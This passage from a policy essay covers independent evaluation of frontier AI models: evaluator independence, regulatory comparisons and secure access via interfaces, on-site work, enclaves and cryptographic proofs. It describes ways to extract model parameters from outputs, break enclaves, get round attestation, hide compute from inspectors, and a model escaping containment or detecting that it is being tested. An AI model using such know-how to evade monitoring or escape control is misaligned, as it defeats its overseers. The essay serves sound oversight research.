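The harder disagreements concern evidence that is confidential but not a trade secret. The number of safety alerts in a month, how quickly staff responded and the share of internal agents being monitored would teach a rival little about building a better model. But a clause covering all "non-public information" would let a developer ask for their removal. NHTSA takes a better approach by limiting confidentiality requests to three listed items in each crash report and leaving everything else open by default. If a company redacts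 its account of a crash, anyone can still see that it did so, and when and where the crash happened. A similar closed list for AI evaluations could protect algorithms, training data and unpatched weaknesses, and let the evaluator decide whether to publish the rest.

### Can an evaluator stay independent inside a company?

Two critics, Edwards and Chiodo, worry that embedded auditors will lose their independence. An evaluator who spends months with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, and will find it awkward to embarrass people they know. OpenAI also reviews and approves each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such checks are normal for anyone who handles sensitive material, but the power to approve people could also lead OpenAI to favour those who seem easier to work with. Evaluators who hope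 to be invited back therefore have a reason to seem accommodating.

People and money also move between evaluators and developers. Of the three researchers OpenAI fired, Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo and Jasmine Wang had led a team at UK AISI. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator who might one day work for a developer, or sell a company to it, has something to lose by writing a harsh report. OpenAI's protocol includes rules on conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods, which should reduce this problem if they are strict enough.

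So far, the evaluators have not behaved as if the AI companies had captured them. Transluce volunteered that it had less access than employees do, Apollo quarrelled publicly with OpenAI within weeks, and METR published an unflattering assessment of four companies. But a more gradual loss of independence would be hard for outsiders to see, because it would mainly involve evaluators withholding criticism. METR admits it was slow to contest redactions, which may be a mild example.

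Keeping evaluators outside the building would not solve the problem. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited the breast-implant maker PIP rather than working inside it, and they still missed its fraud. PIP had chosen and paid them. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure on embedded evaluators, and METR took none from Anthropic and Transluce takes none from OpenAI. But it is still a problem that developers choose their evaluators, and the White House Accord doesn't fix this, because each company hires its own auditor. If a public body chose the evaluators, or rotated them between companies, they would have less reason to please any one developer.

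### The three industries compared

The AI evaluators with the most access now see raw chains of thought, training checkpoints and monitoring records, which are closer to an FDA file than to the crash reports that NHTSA receives. Vehicle and device inspectors also lack employee-level access, but makers must give them specified information, and they have the right to ask for more and the power to keep a product off the market or remove it. An AI evaluator entitled to less information but with the same rights and powers could do more to protect the public than one with wide access that the developer can withdraw.

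Even government testers of AI often lack such powers. Transformer noted of AISI and GPT-5.5 that a developer has no obligation to listen to testers it disagrees with. California's DMV, by contrast, could suspend Cruise's permits when it learned what the company had left out. In AI, the European Commission's powers come closest to the DMV's, but it has had them only since August 2026. Faisal reports that OpenAI has argued against publicly led oversight on the grounds that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and that it prefers companies to host organisations such as Apollo. Expertise is a fair concern, but a government could hire those same organisations and give them a legal right to the evidence.

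Outsiders also know less about AI models after release than about robotaxis or devices. They can count a robotaxi's crashes and sometimes its miles, and they can at least read reports of harm from devices. Developers hold the logs that would show how often an AI model causes harm. California and the EU's code require reports of certain serious incidents, but these go to the authorities. Nobody can calculate a harm rate from them without also knowing how much people use the model.

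| | Autonomous vehicles | Medical devices | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the inspector sees | US: crash reports, plus permit files in California. Europe: design documents, confidential analyses and the authority's own tests | Design, software and manufacturing records, trial results and the factory | Whatever the developer agrees to; at best, checkpoints, raw chains of thought, training and monitoring records, and some staff |
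| What the public sees | US: crash reports, often redacted, and mileage if the company publishes it. Europe: little beyond the approval | US: a summary of the evidence for the riskiest devices, and reports of harm without trade secrets | System cards, and evaluators' reports after redaction |
| Who selects and pays the inspector | US: government agencies. Europe: national authorities, to which makers apply | US: the FDA, partly funded by makers' fees. Europe: the maker chooses and pays a notified body | The developer usually selects; METR and Transluce decline payment |
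| Legal powers | Recalls and fines, suspension of permits in California, refusal of approval in Europe | Refusal of approval, factory inspections and recalls | None for private evaluators; the European Commission can demand documents and access, and impose fines |
| Data after release | US: serious crashes within five days, many lesser ones monthly | US: deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 days, and sometimes further studies | Some serious incidents reported to authorities; developers keep the usage logs |

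## Can deeper access be given without exposing secrets?

Redacting a report does not protect a developer's secrets if someone steals the evaluator's password. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on discussions with 39 experts to list seven security risks of letting outsiders evaluate a frontier model, including model theft and tampering, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in stressing such risks, but most of those listed would worry any organisation that lets contractors into its systems.

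### What there is to steal

Four kinds of secret are at stake:

- Weights: a thief could retrain the model, but would first have to copy a very large file. At one byte per parameter, a model with 744 billion parameters takes up about 744 gigabytes, so a developer can make theft much harder by limiting how much data leaves.
- Training methods: an evaluator can carry these away in memory, whatever the limit on data.
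- User data: conversation logs make tests more realistic, but anyone who breaks into an evaluator's account could read what people told the model in private.
- Knowledge of dangerous capabilities: with its filters off, a model might give an evaluator, or someone using a stolen login, working instructions for a weapon. A list of jailbreaks that succeeded would also help an attacker.

Evaluators have secrets too. If a developer sees their questions, the questions may end up in training data and spoil the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

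Developers and evaluators can protect these secrets in four main ways.

| Method | What the evaluator learns | What stays hidden | Whom or what to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface for internal signals | The model's answers and the signals requested | Weights and code | The developer, to run the stated model and return true values |
| Supervised work on site | Whatever the approved files, tools and staff reveal | Anything the developer withholds | The evaluators' discretion, and the developer's choice of what to show |
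| Confidential computing | The outputs both sides have approved | Weights from the evaluator, and tests from the developer | The chip makers, and the software running on the chips |
| Cryptographic proof | The model's answers, and that a particular set of weights produced them | Weights | The mathematics and the software that implements it |

### Interfaces for internal signals

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, proposed that developers build research interfaces that give outsiders only the access they need for their work. They wanted these interfaces to offer output probabilities, fine-tuning, stable versions and related models of different sizes. Researchers they interviewed thought ordinary queries were enough for many evaluations at the time but might not be for future models.

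With such an interface, the evaluator sends a prompt and names the signals they want, such as the activations at a certain layer. The developer's server checks that the evaluator is allowed to see them, runs the model, copies out the values and logs the request. The software for this already works on very large models. *vLLM-Lens*, a free tool from UK AISI, ran an evaluation on the trillion-parameter model Kimi-K2.5 in under four and a half minutes on four server nodes. The tool handles only the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

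Even a narrow interface can reveal something about a model's design. A language model ends its calculation with a list of d numbers, h, where d is the model's width. It multiplies them by a fixed matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

s = Wh

The vocabulary might have 100,000 tokens and the width might be only 8,000. However many prompts the tester sends, at most 8,000 of the score lists can be independent, and the rest are combinations of those. A tester can therefore find the width by collecting 10,000 varied lists and counting the independent ones. Output probabilities provide nearly the same information, because their logarithms differ from the scores only by a constant for each list. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method to find the widths of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and to recover their final matrices, for less than $20 in queries.

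The leak is limited, since nobody can rebuild a model from its width and final matrix. Raw activations reveal more, and an evaluator can read the width from the length of the list of activations. A developer can reduce the leak by running the evaluator's probe on its own server and returning one score per answer. This suits an evaluator who already knows what to look for, but it makes exploration harder.

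### Supervised work on site

The developer can instead bring evaluators inside, as Anthropic did with METR. The developer vets each person, gives them a computer on its own network and opens only the files they need. It logs what they do, checks anything they want to take away, and closes their accounts at the end. Hurel and colleagues recommend such limits on the scope and duration of access.

Evaluators on site can follow an unexpected lead and ask the engineer who wrote the code what it does, which no interface allows. But the developer has to rely on contracts to protect its training methods, and evaluators who run their tests on the developer's computers expose those tests to the developer. Partly for these reasons, on-site access is hard to extend to many evaluators. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that access to model internals, code and training data was still highly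 limited.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is using it. The program runs in a secure enclave, a sealed part of the machine whose memory the chip encrypts with keys that even the machine's operator can't read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties can use one without showing each other their secrets:

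1. One party starts an enclave, usually on a rented cloud server.
2. The chip produces an attestation, a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Each party checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and the fingerprint against the software it expects.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the test, both encrypted.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
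5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

Anthropic and UK AISI tried this in 2024 with GPT-2, an old public model, and five biology questions from a public dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reported that the evaluation took under two hours once everything was in the enclave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that secure evaluations of this general kind were one to four years away.

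The first test with real secrets came in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had ever processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of prompts. Both evaluations used PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined.

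The pilot protected the prompts less fully than "double-blind" suggests. Google's code for running the model depended on proprietary functions that the team could not replace in time, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. Google also owned the cloud and the services that signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The setup protected well against prompts accidentally entering training data, but less well against a developer determined to read them.

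The evaluators also received only the model's outputs. The pilot therefore made black-box testing more private without making it deeper.

### What enclaves cost

By June 2026, two months before the Gemini pilot, other researchers had shown that an enclave can release internal signals too. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran vLLM-Lens in an enclave on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight H200 chips. GLM-5.1 appears to be the largest model with published measurements of this kind. The paper also gives timings for a second, unnamed model. McCann-Sayles and Verma work with Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave and has an interest in the result.

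| Setup | Second model, no enclave | Second model, in enclave | Extra time | Extra time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Step-by-step mode, no signals read | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Step-by-step mode, reading internal signals | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Normally the computer records the hundreds of operations needed to produce a token and replays them with a single instruction. vLLM-Lens can't copy activations during a replay, so it sends a separate instruction for each operation. Each instruction crosses the encrypted link between the main processor and the graphics chip, and most of the delay caused by the enclave occurs on that link.

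The percentages leave out a larger slowdown. Reading signals in an enclave took the second model nearly five times as long as ordinary use without one, mostly because of the step-by-step mode. An evaluator with 20 business days could tolerate that, but one with three days, like Apollo with GPT-6 Astra, would lose most of the testing time. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest using the slow mode only for the layers under study, but nobody has tried that in this setup yet.

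Model size is another limit. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that current enclaves are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Trask and colleagues ran their enclave on a single H100 chip and plan to move to clusters.

Computing time may not be the main obstacle, though. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed them more. An evaluator who changes the code after every surprising result would need new approval each time. *INTCC* (2026) describes this conflict between fixed, pre-approved software and exploratory work, and proposes enclaves that check each operation as it happens.

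### Cryptographic proofs

A developer can also prove mathematically which model gave an answer. It first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, and no one can feasibly find different weights that produce the same string. When the evaluator sends a prompt, the developer returns the answer with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed weights produce that answer from that prompt but reveals nothing else about them. The evaluator can check the proof with a short calculation.

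This removes the need to trust a chip maker, but the developer normally sees the prompts. The evaluator also learns no more about the model's internals than from an ordinary query, unless the proof covers internal signals too.

Proofs are also slow to make. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving one pass for each of 3,000 test prompts would take a single machine about a month. Participants in the AViD workshop reported that the gap between running a model and proving the run had narrowed over the previous two years, and that real-time proofs for frontier models could plausibly arrive in the coming years.

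An evaluator can save time by asking for proofs of only some answers, chosen at random after the developer has committed to all of them. If the developer had faked 30 of 3,000 answers, checking 300 would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one fake. A trusted machine could also recompute the sampled answers, which takes less computation than proving them. But the results can differ slightly even when nothing was faked, because graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order.

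### A worked example

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a system that combines an enclave, an interface for internal signals, and an egress pipeline that checks everything leaving the enclave.

An evaluator might suspect that a model is hiding knowledge of hazardous biology. The developer loads the weights into the enclave, and the evaluator loads 1,000 questions and a probe. The evaluator's code can request activations through the interface, but not the weights. If each question-and-answer pair has 500 tokens and the model is 8,000 numbers wide, one layer's activations take up about 8 gigabytes. The probe converts them inside the enclave into 1,000 scores, which fit in 4 kilobytes. The egress pipeline can release the scores and block the rest. The evaluator learns whether the probe found signs of hidden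 knowledge, and a thief who intercepted the scores would learn almost nothing about the weights.

According to the paper, the confidential-computing base is ready for production, but someone still has to build and test the standard interface for evaluations. Work with vLLM-Lens by the think tank Pour Demain is a partial substitute, and Pour Demain has demonstrated access controls for a similar architecture. That architecture would let evaluators read and steer activations, calculate gradients, and see which parts of the model handle each token.

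That list omits retraining, which has the best record of exposing hidden abilities. An enclave could in principle hold a temporary copy of the model for an evaluator to retrain, but training needs more memory than answering questions, so a smaller model would reach the size limit. Until someone solves this, evaluators will still need the developer to retrain models for them or let them retrain the models on site.

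*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls for a small pilot facility. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026) announced that a November event in Brussels would include a proposal for a European pilot, with officials from the EU's AI Office on the panel.

### Are enclaves secure enough?

In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, noted the technology's vulnerabilities and lack of security certifications, but still considered enclaves a significant extra layer of defence.

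*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes several ways to break a trusted execution environment (TEE). Someone with physical access can tap the connection between processor and memory to extract keys. Other software on the machine can sometimes read protected data by exploiting shortcuts the processor takes to run faster. Anyone who controls a chip maker's certification keys could forge an attestation without owning the chip.

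The location of the machine therefore matters. In the developer's data centre, the weights are fairly safe from the evaluator, but the developer could attack the hardware to read the test. If the machine is in the evaluator's building, the test is fairly safe and the weights are at risk. The ICML paper offers three arrangements that distribute trust differently. The developer's data centre seems the sensible choice for most tests, because stolen weights would do far more damage than a leaked benchmark, but a government with classified questions might reasonably insist on its own building.

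Enclaves also make it harder to contain dangerous knowledge. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI staff decrypted and graded the answers, and Google could not read them. A dishonest evaluator, or someone with the evaluator's keys, could use a session like this to ask for weapons instructions without the developer noticing. Releasing only total scores would prevent this if the enclave contained a grader that both sides trusted.

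Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help contain a capable model during a test, because if the model altered its own software, the fingerprint would stop matching and the machine would halt. But as Gloria Z notes, the fingerprint records what the machine loaded at the start, so a program that later takes control of the operating system may be able to change files without changing the fingerprint.

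These weaknesses are a good reason to refuse to send weights to every evaluator who asks, but not to refuse to return a few thousand probe scores from the developer's own machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that secure infrastructure can allow deeper scrutiny without weakening security much, and notes that existing measures fall short of what is possible.

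### Was it the right test, on the right model?

An attestation can show that a model answered 1,000 particular prompts. If those prompts look nothing like what an attacker would send, or the model detects that they are a test, the attestation is still valid but is weak evidence about the risk. Keeping the prompts secret makes a bad test harder to spot, because the developer can't see a badly worded question or reproduce a failure to fix it. The evaluator could let a second expert review the prompts, or publish them once they are no longer in use.

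The tested model may also differ from the one people use. Gloria Z explains that an attestation covers one deployment, and the same machine could run a second one with another model or with its monitoring switched off. Neither enclave would reveal the other. The fingerprint may also leave out settings that matter. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service in which the security firm Trail of Bits pointed to feature flags and similar options outside the measured software. If a filter depends on such an option, the developer could turn it off without changing the fingerprint.

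Customers could help check that the model answering them is the one auditors tested. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of test results that a user's software could use to confirm the match. This requires the developer to serve customers from enclaves or prove in some other way which model produced its answers. Anthropic has committed to a prototype that would sign outputs so that others can trace them to a particular set of weights. A cruder option, suggested in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is to give an auditor an employee's account to watch for changes in how the model responds.

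None of this covers machines that the auditor doesn't know about. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, whose owner hides 1% of the work. In about 116 days the hidden share would reach 10^24 operations, the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. To find it, an inspector would have to compare the declared work with physical evidence such as power use, and noise in those measurements could easily hide a 1% discrepancy.
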